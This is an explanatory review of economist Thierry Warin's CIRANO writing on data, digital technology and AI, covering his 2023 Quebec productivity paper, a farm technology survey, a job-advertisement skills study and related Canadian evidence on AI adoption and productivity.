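# Thierry Warin's CIRANO writing on the economic effects of artificial intelligence

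## What has Thierry Warin written for CIRANO about AI and the economy?

Thierry Warin is a Montreal economist who studies international trade, digital markets and the uses of data. He teaches at the business school HEC Montréal and does part of his research at CIRANO (the Center for Interuniversity Research and Analysis on Organizations), a non-profit research centre. Since 2014 he has written roughly fifteen texts for CIRANO, nearly all with co-authors, on big data, artificial intelligence (AI), productivity, farming, digital skills and competition between firms. Most concern data or digital technology in general, and together they do not form a single theory of AI and the economy. The few about AI itself deal mainly with market power and regulation.

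### Some basic terms

AI means computer systems that do tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as recognising an image, forecasting demand or answering a question. Most current systems learn to do this from data, without a programmer writing out every rule. Generative AI produces text, images, code or other content. Digital technology is a much wider category that includes spreadsheets, online shops and soil sensors, all of which can work without AI.

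Productivity is output per unit of input, and economists usually measure it as output per hour worked. Real GDP per person is the value of everything an economy produces, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. A simple identity connects the two:

real GDP per person = (real GDP ÷ hours worked) × (hours worked ÷ population)

The first term on the right is productivity. If it rises by 10 percent while hours worked per person fall by 5 percent, real GDP per person rises by 4.5 percent (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). A technology can therefore make each hour of work more productive without raising real GDP per person by the same amount. A productivity gain in one firm or task may barely change the figures for a whole economy.

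### Career and method

According to his CIRANO profile, Warin holds a Ph.D. in monetary economics and finance from ESSEC Business School in France and has been a CIRANO researcher since 2001. (His IDEAS/RePEc author page instead lists a degree from Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas in 2000, but that entry comes from a crowd-sourced genealogy of economists, and both of his employers list ESSEC.) His papers from the 2000s are mostly about Europe, including tax competition between member states, the euro area's deficit rules, and migration.

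Before joining HEC Montréal, Warin taught at Middlebury College in Vermont, at Polytechnique Montréal and at the Raleigh campus of SKEMA Business School, where he founded and directed an AI laboratory. HEC Montréal's *Thierry Warin* lists him as director of its Department of International Business and holder of a professorship in data science for international business. At CIRANO, he is one of the lead researchers on the world economy and heads a research group, set up in 2023, that applies data science to trade and freight transport.

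Data science connects Warin's earlier work in monetary economics to his later work on AI. He defines it as a combination of mathematics for data analysis, computing, and knowledge of the field where the analyst applies them, and he remarks that people often use "AI" to mean the first two. Much of his research applies such methods to subjects other than AI. In 2020, he and William Sanger used language-analysis software to study speeches by the European Central Bank's presidents. In 2025, he, Lucien Chaffa and Martin Trépanier explored machine-learning alternatives for estimating the gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. AI is a tool in these papers, which have little bearing on its economic effects.

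### CIRANO, its funding and its publications

In its 2026–2027 research programme, CIRANO (2026) describes itself as a network of more than 200 professors, most of them at Quebec universities. Its purpose is to bring academic research to decision-makers in government and business. The Quebec government is its central partner and has just renewed its support for three years. Two CIRANO vice-presidents coordinate the funding of research projects with Quebec's finance ministry, which is also one of the partners for this year's research theme, along with the economy ministry, the Bank of Canada and Transport Canada.

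The governments that Warin and his colleagues advise also help pay for CIRANO's research. They probably influence which subjects get studied, but that doesn't mean they influence the findings. According to CIRANO's standard notice for working papers, reproduced in IDEAS/RePEc's *Contact information of CIRANO*, the ideas in the papers are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the positions of CIRANO or its partners. A recommendation in one of Warin's papers is therefore not CIRANO or Quebec government policy.

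Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, one of Warin's most frequent co-authors, is CIRANO's president and chief executive and a professor at Polytechnique Montréal. In April 2026 she wrote that the 2026–2027 programme would be the last she signed as president. She also sits on the scientific committee, which evaluates project reports before CIRANO releases them.

That evaluation is one of the main differences between CIRANO's series, and the differences matter for how much weight a text can bear:

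- **Project reports** come out of a research agreement with the Quebec government or a contract with another partner. The scientific committee vets both the research plan and the finished report. Most of the new Quebec data in Warin's digital work is in reports of this type, on farming and on digital skills.
- **Working papers** (*Cahiers scientifiques*) have the form of academic articles, and their purpose is to draw comments before or alongside publication in a journal. Warin's working papers on competition belong here.
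- ***Pour réflexion* papers** ("for reflection") are meant to start a discussion. They draw on research results, but the authors alone are responsible for them, and CIRANO does not promise the committee review that it promises for project reports. Warin's 2023 paper on productivity is of this kind, so its proposals are best read as an informed argument and not as the findings of a study.
- **Burgundy reports** are syntheses on questions of general interest, written to feed public debate.
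- **Book chapters** appear in volumes such as *Le Québec économique*, which CIRANO publishes. Warin contributed to two chapters in the 2020 volume, on digital transformation.

### The works from 2014 to 2025

CIRANO's *Publications* list has 51 entries for Warin, many of them on the euro, hazardous materials or trade. The table below lists those that bear on AI, data or digital technology and the economy, with dates and series numbers from IDEAS/RePEc. The last column shows whether each text is about AI or about digital technology more broadly.

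| Year | Title | Co-authors | Type | Subject | AI itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | *Un état des lieux sur les données massives* | de Marcellis-Warin, Troadec, Sanger, Nembot | Burgundy report 2014rb-01 | Big data | No, data generally |
| 2020 | *Innovation in Digital Ecosystems* | Marty | Working paper 2020s-10 | Competition policy for digital markets | No, digital generally |
| 2020 | *Les enjeux du numérique dans le secteur agricole* | Royer, de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier, Panot, Mondin | Project report 2020rp-12 | Digital technology on farms | No, digital generally |
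| 2020 | *Keystone Players and Complementors* | Marty | Working paper 2020s-61 | Large platforms and the firms that depend on them | No, digital generally |
| 2020 | *Visa Acquiring Plaid* (sequel in 2021) | Marty | Working papers 2020s-62 and 2021s-39 | Purchases of start-ups by dominant firms | No, digital generally |
| 2020 | *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* | de Marcellis-Warin, Marty, Thelisson | Working paper 2020s-64 | Checking algorithms before they do harm | Yes |
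| 2020 | *Digital Platforms' Information Concentration* | Marty | Working paper 2020s-70 | Platforms' hold on information | No, digital generally |
| 2020 | *Science des données, réseaux sociaux et politiques publiques* | Aubert, de Marcellis-Warin | Book chapter | Data science in public policy | No, data generally |
| 2020 | *La révolution numérique appliquée à l'agriculture au Québec* | Royer, de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier | Book chapter | Digital technology on farms | No, digital generally |
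| 2023 | *Vers une économie de données* | None | *Pour réflexion* 2023pr-03 | Quebec's productivity | Partly: data, with AI as one case |
| 2023 | *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion* | Marty | Working paper 2023s-26 | Pricing algorithms that learn | Yes |
| 2023, 2024 | *Évaluation des compétences numériques dans les emplois au Québec et au Canada* | Aubert, Bourdeau, Sénegas, Schneider | Project reports 2023rp-24 and 2024rp-05 | Digital skills in jobs | No, digital generally |
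| 2025 | *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* | Marty | *Pour réflexion* 2025pr-09 | Pricing software and consumers | Partly: pricing software, AI included |
| 2025 | *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* | Marty | Working paper 2025s-27 | Data and computing power as sources of advantage | Yes |
| 2025 | *Aligning Sustainability Disclosure Standards with Trustworthy AI Governance* | Hubert, de Marcellis-Warin, Saba | *Pour réflexion* 2025pr-14 | Corporate reporting and AI governance | Yes |

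Only four of the fifteen rows are plainly about AI, and none of those four is a study of productivity, wages or employment. The texts that deal with productivity and skills are about data and digital tools more broadly. Anyone who cites Warin's CIRANO work as evidence on the economic effects of AI therefore has to apply conclusions about data and digital tools to AI, which is not always safe.

The 2023 productivity paper is also the only publication in the table that Warin wrote alone. Frédéric Marty, a competition specialist at CNRS, France's national research organisation, co-wrote eight of the others, and de Marcellis-Warin co-wrote six. The views on competition in particular are therefore joint ones.

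The 2014 report surveyed big data, meaning data sets too large or too fast-moving for ordinary tools. At the time, "big data" was the usual name for what many people now discuss as AI. EconPapers' *CIRANO Burgundy Reports* lists the report under five authors. The 2020 chapter, written with de Marcellis-Warin and Benoit Aubert, an HEC Montréal colleague, considered data science and social networks in relation to public policy.

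Some related work is not in the table. According to his CIRANO profile, Warin was on the team that compared AI training programmes in several places, but IDEAS/RePEc lists only de Marcellis-Warin as author of the resulting 2022 report. Warin also wrote short articles that year on how data science might help strained supply chains. In a 2025 article, Warin, Marty and de Marcellis-Warin argue for regulating AI in proportion to its risks. The article appeared in the journal *Revue économique* rather than a CIRANO series, but CIRANO announced it in *Thierry Warin, Frédéric Marty and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin publish an article* (2025).

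Nothing newer by Warin has turned up in CIRANO's series in 2026. By mid-November, IDEAS/RePEc listed 25 project reports for the year, none of them by him. Its list of 2026 working papers, as of June, and its list of *Pour réflexion* papers and magazine articles, as of May, also had nothing by him, but those two lists could be missing a paper from the second half of the year.

CIRANO's 2026–2027 programme names Warin as a lead researcher on five projects. Four are about trade, transport or the regional economy around the St. Lawrence and the Great Lakes. The fifth is an exploratory study of AI in Quebec's food sectors, with Annie Royer of Université Laval, de Marcellis-Warin and Ingrid Peignier, who all worked on the 2020 farming report. The study is meant to describe how those sectors use AI, its economic potential there, and the social and economic problems that come with it. It was still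 under way in April 2026 and would be his first CIRANO study of AI in a particular industry. Warin also belongs to a team that wants to test people's digital skills directly, because people who rate their own skills do not know which ones they lack. Aubert and Simon Bourdeau published a report on that subject in 2026, without Warin as a co-author.

### How often other economists cite the work

EconPapers is a website for searching RePEc (Research Papers in Economics), an index of economics papers. As of March 2026, its page *Details about Thierry Warin* showed four citations for the 2020 farming report, two for the 2014 big-data report, and none for the 2023 productivity paper or the skills reports.

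The papers on AI itself were cited little more often. *Deciphering Algorithmic Collusion* had one citation. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulations* had two citations for one online version and one for another, and these may overlap. The 2025 papers had none, though they had been out for less than fifteen months. The most-cited item on AI, with eight citations, was a 2022 article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, not a CIRANO text. It covers AI and the manipulation of consumers and has the same four authors as the market-manipulation paper.

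These numbers are small because academic economists rarely cite CIRANO's project reports, whoever writes them. Four citations is respectable for the series, and CitEc ranks the farming report eleventh among all of CIRANO's project reports.

The counts are also incomplete. CitEc finds references only in documents that RePEc indexes, so the counts omit any ministry memo, law review or farmers' magazine that relied on one of these reports. Its coverage of Warin's own output has gaps too. HEC Montréal lists eight journal articles by him for 2025, whereas EconPapers lists one as a journal article and has copies of two others among its working papers. The missing articles include one on public perceptions of AI in the journal *AI & Society*. A better test of government-commissioned reports would be whether officials used them, which no citation index measures.

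Warin's career citation totals are higher, but they come from work on other subjects. In November 2024, CitEc listed 123 citations for him and an h-index of 5, meaning that five of his works had at least five citations each. Four works account for 65 of the 123 citations: a study of migration within Europe, a test of a theory about currency unions, a review of research on innovations that spread from poorer to richer countries, and an early paper on European taxes.

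## How does Warin think AI could make Quebec more productive?

Warin (2023), in *Vers une économie de données* ("Towards a data economy"), argues that investing in AI is only a first stage and that Quebec firms will gain most from it if they rebuild their businesses around data. He wrote the short paper in August 2023 for a consultation by Quebec's finance minister, Eric Girard, who had asked experts how the province could close the wealth gap with its main trading partners. The paper argues for a policy direction but does not estimate how much AI would add to productivity.

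### The gap with Ontario

Warin starts from the government's targets of cutting Ontario's lead over Quebec in real GDP per person to below 10 percent by 2026 and eliminating it by 2036. The finance ministry expected 80 percent of the rise in Quebec's real GDP per person to come from productivity, because the province's population is ageing and it can't count on many more workers.

By the ministry's figures, Quebec would have to grow 0.8 percentage points a year faster than Ontario to catch up by 2036. Over the 13 years from 2023, that would close a lead of about 11 percent (1.008^13 ≈ 1.109). Ontario's actual lead was somewhat larger, at 13.5 percent in 2022, according to the Ministère des Finances du Québec's report on the consultation, *Accroître le potentiel économique du Québec* (2023). Closing that lead by 2036 would take about 0.9 points a year.

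Quebec has kept up roughly this pace. In its March 2026 budget, the Ministère des Finances du Québec reported that Ontario's lead shrank from 15.9 percent in 2018 to a low of 10.2 percent in 2024, which means Quebec's real GDP per person grew about 0.85 points a year faster than Ontario's. But Ontario's fell by 0.3 percent over those six years, while Quebec's rose by 4.9 percent. If Ontario starts growing at 1 percent a year again, Quebec will need close to 2 percent to keep catching up at this pace.

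Ontario's firms can buy the same AI as Quebec's, and a tool that makes both provinces 5 percent more productive doesn't narrow the productivity gap between them. To close the gap, Warin's strategy would have to make Quebec firms better than Ontario firms at using AI and data, and he doesn't explain why it would.

### From unexplained growth to a data economy

The argument itself begins with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Economists calculate it by subtraction, following a method that Robert Solow published in 1957:

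residual = output growth − (α × capital growth) − ((1 − α) × labour growth)

α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often about one third. Suppose output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and hours worked by 1.5 percent. Capital accounts for 1 point of growth and labour for another, which leaves a residual of 1 point. Economists usually attribute the residual to better technology and organisation, although it also includes any errors in measuring the other terms.

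Warin gives no figure for Quebec's residual. He uses the concept to move from productivity to innovation, then asks which innovations deserve investment. This reasoning leaves out the other way to raise output per hour, giving workers more equipment. Quebec also trails Ontario in business investment, which the ministry put at $14,842 per private-sector job in 2022, compared with $17,066 in Ontario.

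Warin compares two rates of return to choose between innovations. The private return, which he calls the internal rate of return, is what the investor earns. The social return is what everyone gains, including people who paid nothing. A firm that needs to earn 10 percent will reject a project that would earn it 6 percent, even if gains to customers and to competitors who copy the idea would bring the social return to 30 percent. This is the usual economic case for public support of research.

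Warin calls innovations with high social returns systemic or infrastructure innovations, and he counts AI among them. He cites the growth theorist Paul Romer to support the general claim that such innovations are among the most profitable, but he offers no evidence on the social return of AI in particular. A high social return is also not enough to justify a subsidy. If the private return is already attractive, public money may pay for investments that firms would have made anyway.

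Warin treats the heavy investment Quebec had already made in AI as a first stage and proposes a second, which he describes as moving from AI to data science. Data science has three parts: mathematics, computing and the field of application. He would give priority to the field of application because it covers each industry's data and business models. A bank and a dairy farm might use the same algorithm, but they would need different data and would have to change different decisions.

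The result would be a data economy, in which firms and governments systematically use data to make decisions. Warin expects this to improve the allocation of resources and to help governments monitor markets and spot failures early. He also links the data economy to the platform economy, in which firms connect many users through a digital service and learn from the data those users produce. But he describes no Quebec firm that has made the change, so it is hard to tell what a typical manufacturer or retailer would do differently.

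The ministry estimated that about two thirds of Quebec's shortfall in output per job came from its mix of industries, and about one third from lower productivity within the same industries. Warin's strategy is aimed at firms in every sector, so it would most directly affect the within-industry third. It would affect the other two thirds only if it also helped high-productivity industries grow faster than the rest.

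### The crop example

Warin's one extended example is farming. A farmer decides in spring what to plant, using prices that reflect past conditions. If too many farmers choose the same crop, the price falls at harvest and they plant less of it the next year. The price system corrects the mistake, but only afterwards (*ex post*), and by then the farmers, who cannot undo their planting, have lost money.

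With large data sets and AI forecasts, farmers would learn about likely market conditions before planting (*ex ante*). Their expectations would be more accurate, so less market correction would be needed. Warin also expects the tools to help farmers grow the crop better, but the main gain in the example comes from less uncertainty. Measured productivity would rise because farmers would use less labour, seed and fertiliser on crops that sell for little.

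The mechanism is plausible, and it should matter most where decisions are hard to reverse. Warin doesn't discuss two complications. Futures markets, where traders agree today on a price for later delivery, already give farmers some of this information for major crops. A forecast can also turn out wrong because farmers act on it. If every farmer reads that soybean prices will be high and plants soybeans, prices will be low, so a useful system has to predict how farmers will respond to its own predictions. In their 2020 farming report, Warin and his colleagues had studied whether Quebec farmers use digital tools in this way.

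Warin's short 2022 articles on data science and supply chains deal with logistics and not with Quebec's overall productivity.

### What he recommends

The recommendations come mostly in the conclusion of the paper. Warin proposes that Quebec should:

- teach data science from an early age;
- offer retraining to workers who want to learn to work with data;
- invest in advanced data centres and reliable internet access across the province;
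- open up public data and form partnerships with private firms to use it;
- create financial incentives, such as investment funds for data-science start-ups;
- help traditional industries to adopt more digital business models, through workshops and training;
- set rules to protect privacy and keep data secure;
- align its economic policies with those of key partners, above all the United States.

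Warin gives no cost, numerical target or estimated effect for any of the eight measures. The numerical targets in the paper are the government's own, for the gap with Ontario, and the only programme budgets are American, such as the US$280 billion of the CHIPS and Science Act. Warin also doesn't rank the measures, so a government that could fund only some of them would not know from the paper which to choose.

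Warin gives no estimate of the data economy's effect, so it can't be compared with other policy goals in the same consultation. A short discussion paper can't be expected to cost eight programmes, but the ministry did estimate the effects of other goals. Using its economic model, it found that an extra $7 billion a year of business investment would eventually raise productivity by 2.9 percent and real GDP per person by 5.5 percent. Raising Quebec's high-school graduation rate to Ontario's level would add 0.4 percent to real GDP per person.

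The advice on the United States is now the most outdated. Warin based it on the Biden administration's industrial policy and on his view that almost no tangible barriers separated the Quebec and US economies. By 2025, CIRANO was publishing work on the effects of a Canada–US tariff war, as the IDEAS/RePEc list shows.

### What the government did with the consultation

The ministry published its report in November 2023. It lists 22 experts, including Warin and Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, and summarises their advice without attributing it to individuals. The advice includes adopting a data strategy and concentrating on innovations that help firms move their business models towards data and AI. The wording of the second item is so close to Warin's own that it probably comes from his submission. Neither item is in the summary's list of main recommendations, though that list includes digitising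 the public administration.

The government's only immediate measure was to renew a tax credit for investment and innovation, known as C3i. It refunds 15, 20 or 25 percent of eligible investment, depending on the region, and costs nearly $1.3 billion over five years. The existing credit covered manufacturing equipment, computer hardware and management software, so a firm could claim it for the tools of a data-based business or for a new machine that left the rest of the business unchanged. The government promised to analyse the other recommendations over the following months. There is no known published reply to Warin's paper from the government or another economist.

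In *Combler l'écart de niveau de vie*, also written for the consultation, Michaud (2023) urged the government to reassess what it was already doing before adding new measures. He was not answering Warin, but his advice would count against launching eight new initiatives at once.

### Do firms have to change for AI to pay?

Warin's two stages imply that AI will raise productivity much less in a firm that changes nothing else. He presented no data on this in 2023. Jiang Li, of the federal industry department, and Huju Liu, of Statistics Canada, have since studied a closely related question and summarise their results in Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026).

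Li and Liu linked a survey of firms' technology use to administrative business records, and first looked at which firms adopt AI. In the pooled 2019 and 2021 surveys, firms that used data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms that did not. The difference was 8.1 points for advanced robotics, 3.0 for training employees in information technology, 2.8 for cloud computing and 2.0 for research and development. They call these complementary capabilities.

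They then compared the labour productivity of firms with and without AI, adding more controls at each step:

| What the comparison takes into account | Productivity advantage of AI users |
|---|---|
| Industry, size, age, capital intensity, ownership and trade | 16.8% |
| The same, plus productivity before adopting AI | 10.2% |
| The same, plus complementary capabilities | 5.1% (not statistically significant) |

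At the second step, more than a third of the original advantage disappears because firms that adopted AI were already more productive. At the third, a similar amount disappears or becomes uncertain. Li and Liu also found no significant relationship between adopting AI and short-term productivity growth. They conclude that AI works best as part of a wider digital transformation, which is close to Warin's view.

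The numbers support only part of that conclusion. They show that one can't credit AI alone with the 16.8 percent, but they would look much the same if data analytics and robotics raised productivity by themselves and AI added little to either. To rule that out, one would have to check whether AI brings a larger gain in firms with these capabilities than in firms without them, and the published summary has no such comparison. The study also measures capabilities rather than business models, and a firm can rent cloud storage and train its staff while selling the same product in the same way.

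The 5.1 percent figure also does not prove that the effect is zero, since the true effect could be positive but too small for the data to detect. The adoption data predate the spread of generative AI, which firms can use with far less preparation. The study is decent evidence that the conditions around AI in a firm matter, but weak evidence about what today's systems can do.

In *From Hype to Output*, a policy study for the C.D. Howe Institute in Toronto, Wyonch (2026) reaches a similar view from the history of earlier technologies. She relies on the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. When a firm adopts a new general-purpose technology, its employees spend time cleaning data, learning the tools and redesigning their work. The results are valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count them as output. Wyonch distinguishes a "replace" phase,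 in which AI takes over from older tools within the same routines, from a "reimagine" phase, in which firms restructure around it. In the studies she cites, generative AI raises labour productivity in particular tasks or departments by 17 percent on average. She expects much larger gains only when firms reach the "reimagine" phase.

That phase corresponds closely to Warin's second stage, but Wyonch puts the substantial gains a decade or more away. That would be 2036 at the earliest, the year Quebec is supposed to have caught up. AI has improved quickly since the research she relies on, so the wait may be shorter. She reports projections that AI will add between 0.35 and 1.13 percentage points to Canada's annual labour productivity growth over ten years. The upper end is larger than the 0.8 points Quebec needs, but Ontario would share in the gain.

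Adoption figures don't suggest that Quebec is pulling ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, 12.2 percent of Canadian businesses were using AI to produce goods or services, twice the share of a year earlier, and Quebec was above the national average. In the third quarter, 14.5 percent of Canadian businesses planned to use it within a year. (Statistics Canada describes these firms as additional to those already using AI, while Wyonch compares the two shares directly and finds an increase of only 2.3 points.) Ontario was the only province where an above-average share of businesses planned to use AI, and Quebec businesses showed little interest in using more. Large Quebec firms were also adopting AI faster than small ones, which matters because 31.4 percent of the province's employees work in firms with fewer than 50 people. These surveys are more than a year old, and use is probably higher now.

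Firms' reasons for not using AI suggest which of Warin's recommendations could help. Among businesses with no plans to use AI, 78.1 percent said it was not relevant to what they sell. Workshops for traditional industries might change their minds if they show firms uses they had not thought of, but more data centres won't. Other firms mentioned a lack of knowledge or worries about privacy, which training and clear privacy rules could address. Wyonch would give adoption priority over infrastructure. Canada imports much of the equipment for data centres, and the centres need few workers once they are running.

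She also cites a finding that is harder to reconcile with Warin's argument. Corrado and colleagues (2025) found that data makes the firms that own it more efficient, but that proprietary data sets slow the spread of innovation to other firms, and that the second effect has so far been larger. If this is right, a data-based business model can have a high private return and a low social one, the reverse of what Warin's case for public support requires. His proposal to open up public data would help somewhat, since more firms could use the same information. It would not open the data that large companies keep to themselves, a problem he discusses in his work with Frédéric Marty on competition.

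### Is real GDP per person the right measure?

Some economists reject the target that Warin took as his starting point. *L'obsession du rattrapage de l'Ontario nuisible pour le Québec* (2023), a press release with comments by Mathieu Dufour and Guillaume Hébert, put purchasing power in Quebec 0.6 percent above Ontario's in 2022. If so, there was no real gap in living standards to close. Fortin, an economist at the Université du Québec à Montréal who also took part in the consultation, has challenged the common claim that Quebec lags far behind. The objection concerns the purpose of the policy more than its means, because higher output per hour would still be worth having if living standards in the two provinces were already equal.

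Warin used the government's measure without objection in 2023 but has since criticised GDP. In the CIRANO working paper *GDP 5.0*, Warin and Elimam (2025) argue that GDP leaves out inequality, unpaid care work and environmental damage, and that national borders no longer match the places where firms create value. One of their examples is a smartphone designed in California and assembled in China from African minerals. They propose using machine learning to combine company transactions, satellite images, sensor readings and social indicators into indices that update almost continuously. The name comes from Japan's "Society 5.0", a plan for using advanced technology to solve social problems, which Warin had recommended to Quebec as a model in 2023.

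This proposal uses AI for measurement, not as a source of growth. Faster, more local data could still help answer the productivity question, for instance by showing within months whether firms that adopt AI become more productive than their neighbours. The composite indices are less suited to this because they mix output with health, happiness and forest cover, which leaves no natural unit to divide by hours worked. Someone also has to decide how much improvement in air quality makes up for a dollar of lost production, and that can't be calculated from the data.

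## What did his studies of farms and job advertisements find?

In Warin's crop example, farmers use AI forecasts to decide what to plant. The Quebec farmers he and his colleagues surveyed in 2019 mostly reported using digital tools for other things, such as tracking cows, checking greenhouse temperatures and applying pesticides. That survey and a later study of job advertisements cover digital technology in general, and both teams collected their data before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

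### What Quebec farmers were using

For *Les enjeux du numérique dans le secteur agricole*, Royer, de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed more than twenty people from farms, suppliers, research centres and government. They then surveyed farmers in three sectors online. Warin is the fourth of the six authors.

| | Dairy | Greenhouse | Grain |
|---|---|---|---|
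| Farmers who answered | 121 | 47 | 46 |
| Use digital tools on all or part of the farm | 75% | 56% | 76% |
| Call purchase cost a major obstacle | 61% | 62% | 65% |
| Call constantly changing technology a major obstacle | 28% | 38% | 46% |
| Call uncertain profitability a major obstacle | 27% | 30% | 35% |
| See a risk of losing autonomy to suppliers | 50% | 37% | 46% |

The usage figures are probably too high for Quebec as a whole. Farmers chose whether to answer, and those who already liked technology seem to have answered more often. In the companion chapter, *La révolution numérique appliquée à l'agriculture au Québec* (2020), Royer and her co-authors report that 37 percent of the dairy sample used milking robots, compared with about 11 to 15 percent of Quebec farms.

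Some results also rest on very few people, because Royer and colleagues calculated the percentages for particular tools from the users alone. Of the 91 dairy users, 74 percent had phone or tablet applications, 57 percent had milk production sensors and 53 percent had cow movement sensors. All 26 greenhouse users monitored temperature digitally. Of the 35 grain users, 69 percent used digital tools to apply pesticides and 60 percent to apply fertiliser.

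Sixty-six percent of the dairy users called higher milk productivity a very important benefit, about the same share as for animal health, and 57 percent said the same of profitability. These figures are users' opinions. The team did not compare yields or costs on farms with and without the tools, so the survey can't establish whether productivity rose or by how much.

Cost was the main obstacle in all three sectors. Quebec's farms are generally smaller than those in the rest of Canada, so the price of a machine is spread over fewer animals or acres. Milking robots also require cows that can walk to them, and only 23 percent of Quebec's cows live in barns where they can move freely, so many dairy farmers would have to pay to adapt their barns as well as buy the robot.

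Nearly all the interviewees put poor internet connections first among the reasons for slow adoption. Most of the surveyed farmers were satisfied with their service, though about one dairy farmer in five had serious problems. An online survey is a bad way to settle the disagreement, because the farmers with the worst connections are the least likely to fill it in.

A large majority of farmers also felt they were not getting the full potential out of their tools. This fits Warin's later view that investing in technology is only a first stage, although the farmers were judging their own performance. In the grain and greenhouse groups, 46 percent bought from a single supplier to avoid compatibility problems.

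### Where AI comes in

None of the survey percentages is specific to AI. The main question grouped precision tools, automated machinery and robotics together, so a farmer who used GPS on a tractor counted the same as one who used a machine-learning algorithm.

The team's findings on AI are mostly examples in the chapter. Some Quebec poultry farms were testing algorithms that learn from feed consumption. Up to two weeks ahead, they could predict with 90 percent accuracy the day and hour when the birds would reach their ideal weight. Weeding robots could use image recognition to detect pests and diseases. Motorleaf, a Montreal company, used AI to forecast greenhouse harvests. The first two examples come from a newspaper article and the third from the company itself, so none is an independent test. Royer and colleagues described the poultry and weeding tools as still marginal in Quebec.

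Motorleaf's service is the closest of these to Warin's crop example, but it predicts a grower's own harvest rather than the market price. The 2020 report describes market forecasting mainly as a danger, because a supplier with data from a large share of farms could predict harvests before anyone else and use that knowledge to time its own purchases and sales.

The later CIRANO project on AI in Quebec's food sectors could fill this gap, but no results from it are known. Obvia, an observatory at Université Laval that studies the social effects of AI, had already published a white paper on data and AI in the sector, *Valorisation des données numériques et application concertée de l'IA* (2021).

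### Who should control farm data?

Much of the advice in the farm report comes from the interviewees. They wanted the government first to help farms equip themselves, through studies of which tools pay for themselves, training for agronomists and future farmers, and better rural internet. It would then set rules on data, starting with who owns the data that a farm's machines collect. The surveyed farmers had similar priorities and also asked for financial support.

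To prepare for the second step, Royer and colleagues compared foreign codes for handling farm data. In the United States, a farm lobby and 34 companies and organisations had drawn up 13 principles, and a law firm checks suppliers' contracts against them before a supplier can use the accompanying label. France had a similar charter and label, but only five companies had earned it. None of the codes is legally binding.

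France and Britain had working data-sharing platforms, but a European platform project that received €2.5 million from the European Commission ended in 2016 and showed no recent activity. The team thought it was too early to measure the effects of such platforms on farming, and it did not pick one model for Quebec to copy.

Making data public may not achieve much by itself, which matters for Warin's later proposal to open up government data. In March 2020, Quebec's open-data portal already had 29 data sets on farming and food, and the federal portal had 645 on farming, but the interviewees hardly mentioned either.

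The farm research reached the government, at least indirectly. Quebec's agriculture ministry supported the study and later asked CIRANO for ideas on reviving the food sector and making the province more self-sufficient. Rousseau (2020) responded with *La durabilité, la traçabilité et la pérennité du secteur agroalimentaire québécois*, which argues for faster digitisation. Christophe Mondin co-wrote both that paper and the farm report, *Les enjeux du numérique dans le secteur agricole*. IDEAS/RePEc lists Rousseau's paper and a 2024 CIRANO report on mining technology among the works that cite the farm report. Three of the farm report's authors also worked on the mining report, so these citations are weak evidence of its influence outside CIRANO.

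CIRANO also promoted the work to a wider audience. In the press release for CIRANO's *Le Québec économique 9* (2021), de Marcellis-Warin said the free electronic edition, a first for the series, should inspire more of Quebec's decision-makers. Royer, de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues (2021) presented the farming chapter at a panel the following month.

### How the team analysed job advertisements

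The second study looks at what employers ask of workers. Aubert, Bourdeau and colleagues (2024), in *Évaluation des compétences numériques dans les emplois au Québec et au Canada*, analysed job advertisements from the website Indeed. Warin is the third of five authors. An earlier version by Aubert, Warin and colleagues (2023) has nearly the same abstract and the same conclusions. The team worked as follows:

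1. They interviewed four recruitment specialists and chose Indeed because it carries a wide range of jobs and lets employers post for free.
2. They collected 3,020 advertisements between January and March 2022 to test their tools, then 10,990 in October 2022 for the analysis. These came from eleven cities, including Montreal, Quebec City, Toronto and Vancouver.
3. They removed web addresses, emojis and common words such as "the", and cut the remaining text into sequences of one, two or three words. Most of the analysis uses pairs, because a single word such as "office" could mean either Microsoft's software or a room.
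4. They sorted the terms by hand into job types, skills and technologies, and divided the technologies into office tools and more advanced ones.
5. They counted the advertisements that contained each term and looked at which terms appeared together.

To find what set one city apart, they also calculated a score for each term:

relative importance = (a ÷ b) − (c ÷ d)

Here *a* is the number of times the term occurs in that city's advertisements, *b* is the total number of words in them, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for the comparison group. If "machine learning" occurred 30 times per 100,000 words in Montreal and 10 times per 100,000 elsewhere, its score would be 0.0002. A term with a high score is distinctive but can still be rare.

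Machine learning and computer vision were distinctive of Montreal's English-language advertisements, and AI was distinctive of Toronto's, but none of these terms was among the most common technology terms in the whole sample.

### Basic skills and advanced ones

Nearly all of the most common technology terms refer to Microsoft's office software. In English, "Microsoft Office" appeared in 705 advertisements, "Word Excel" in 494, and "computer science" in only 85. In French, "suite Office" appeared in 174 and "analyse données" (data analysis) in 32. Customer service was by far the most common type of work, and the one for which employers most often asked for office software.

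Aubert and colleagues expected to find the programming languages Python and R in many advertisements, but concluded instead that employers were asking for skills at level "1.0", not "4.0".

They also calculated how many advertisements mention any technology at all:

| Advertisements | Mention technology | Mention technology beyond office tools |
|---|---|---|
| All in French | 29% | 17.5% |
| All in English | 35% | 21.5% |
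| Quebec, in English | 33% | 17% |
| Rest of Canada, in English | 36% | 23% |

The text and the chart of these results seem to differ on how rare advanced skills are. According to the text, about 20 percent of the advertisements that mention technology call for more than office skills, which would be roughly 7 percent of all advertisements. The chart appears to show about 20 percent of *all* advertisements. If so, around three in five advertisements that mention technology call for more than office skills (21.5 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.61), and the contrast between basic and advanced skills is much weaker.

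Even the higher number would not mean that many employers wanted programmers, because the team's list of advanced terms includes words as broad as "system", "information" and "data". The most common "advanced" phrase in English was "data entry", which appeared in 293 advertisements. The counts of individual phrases are therefore better evidence for the central finding than the percentages.

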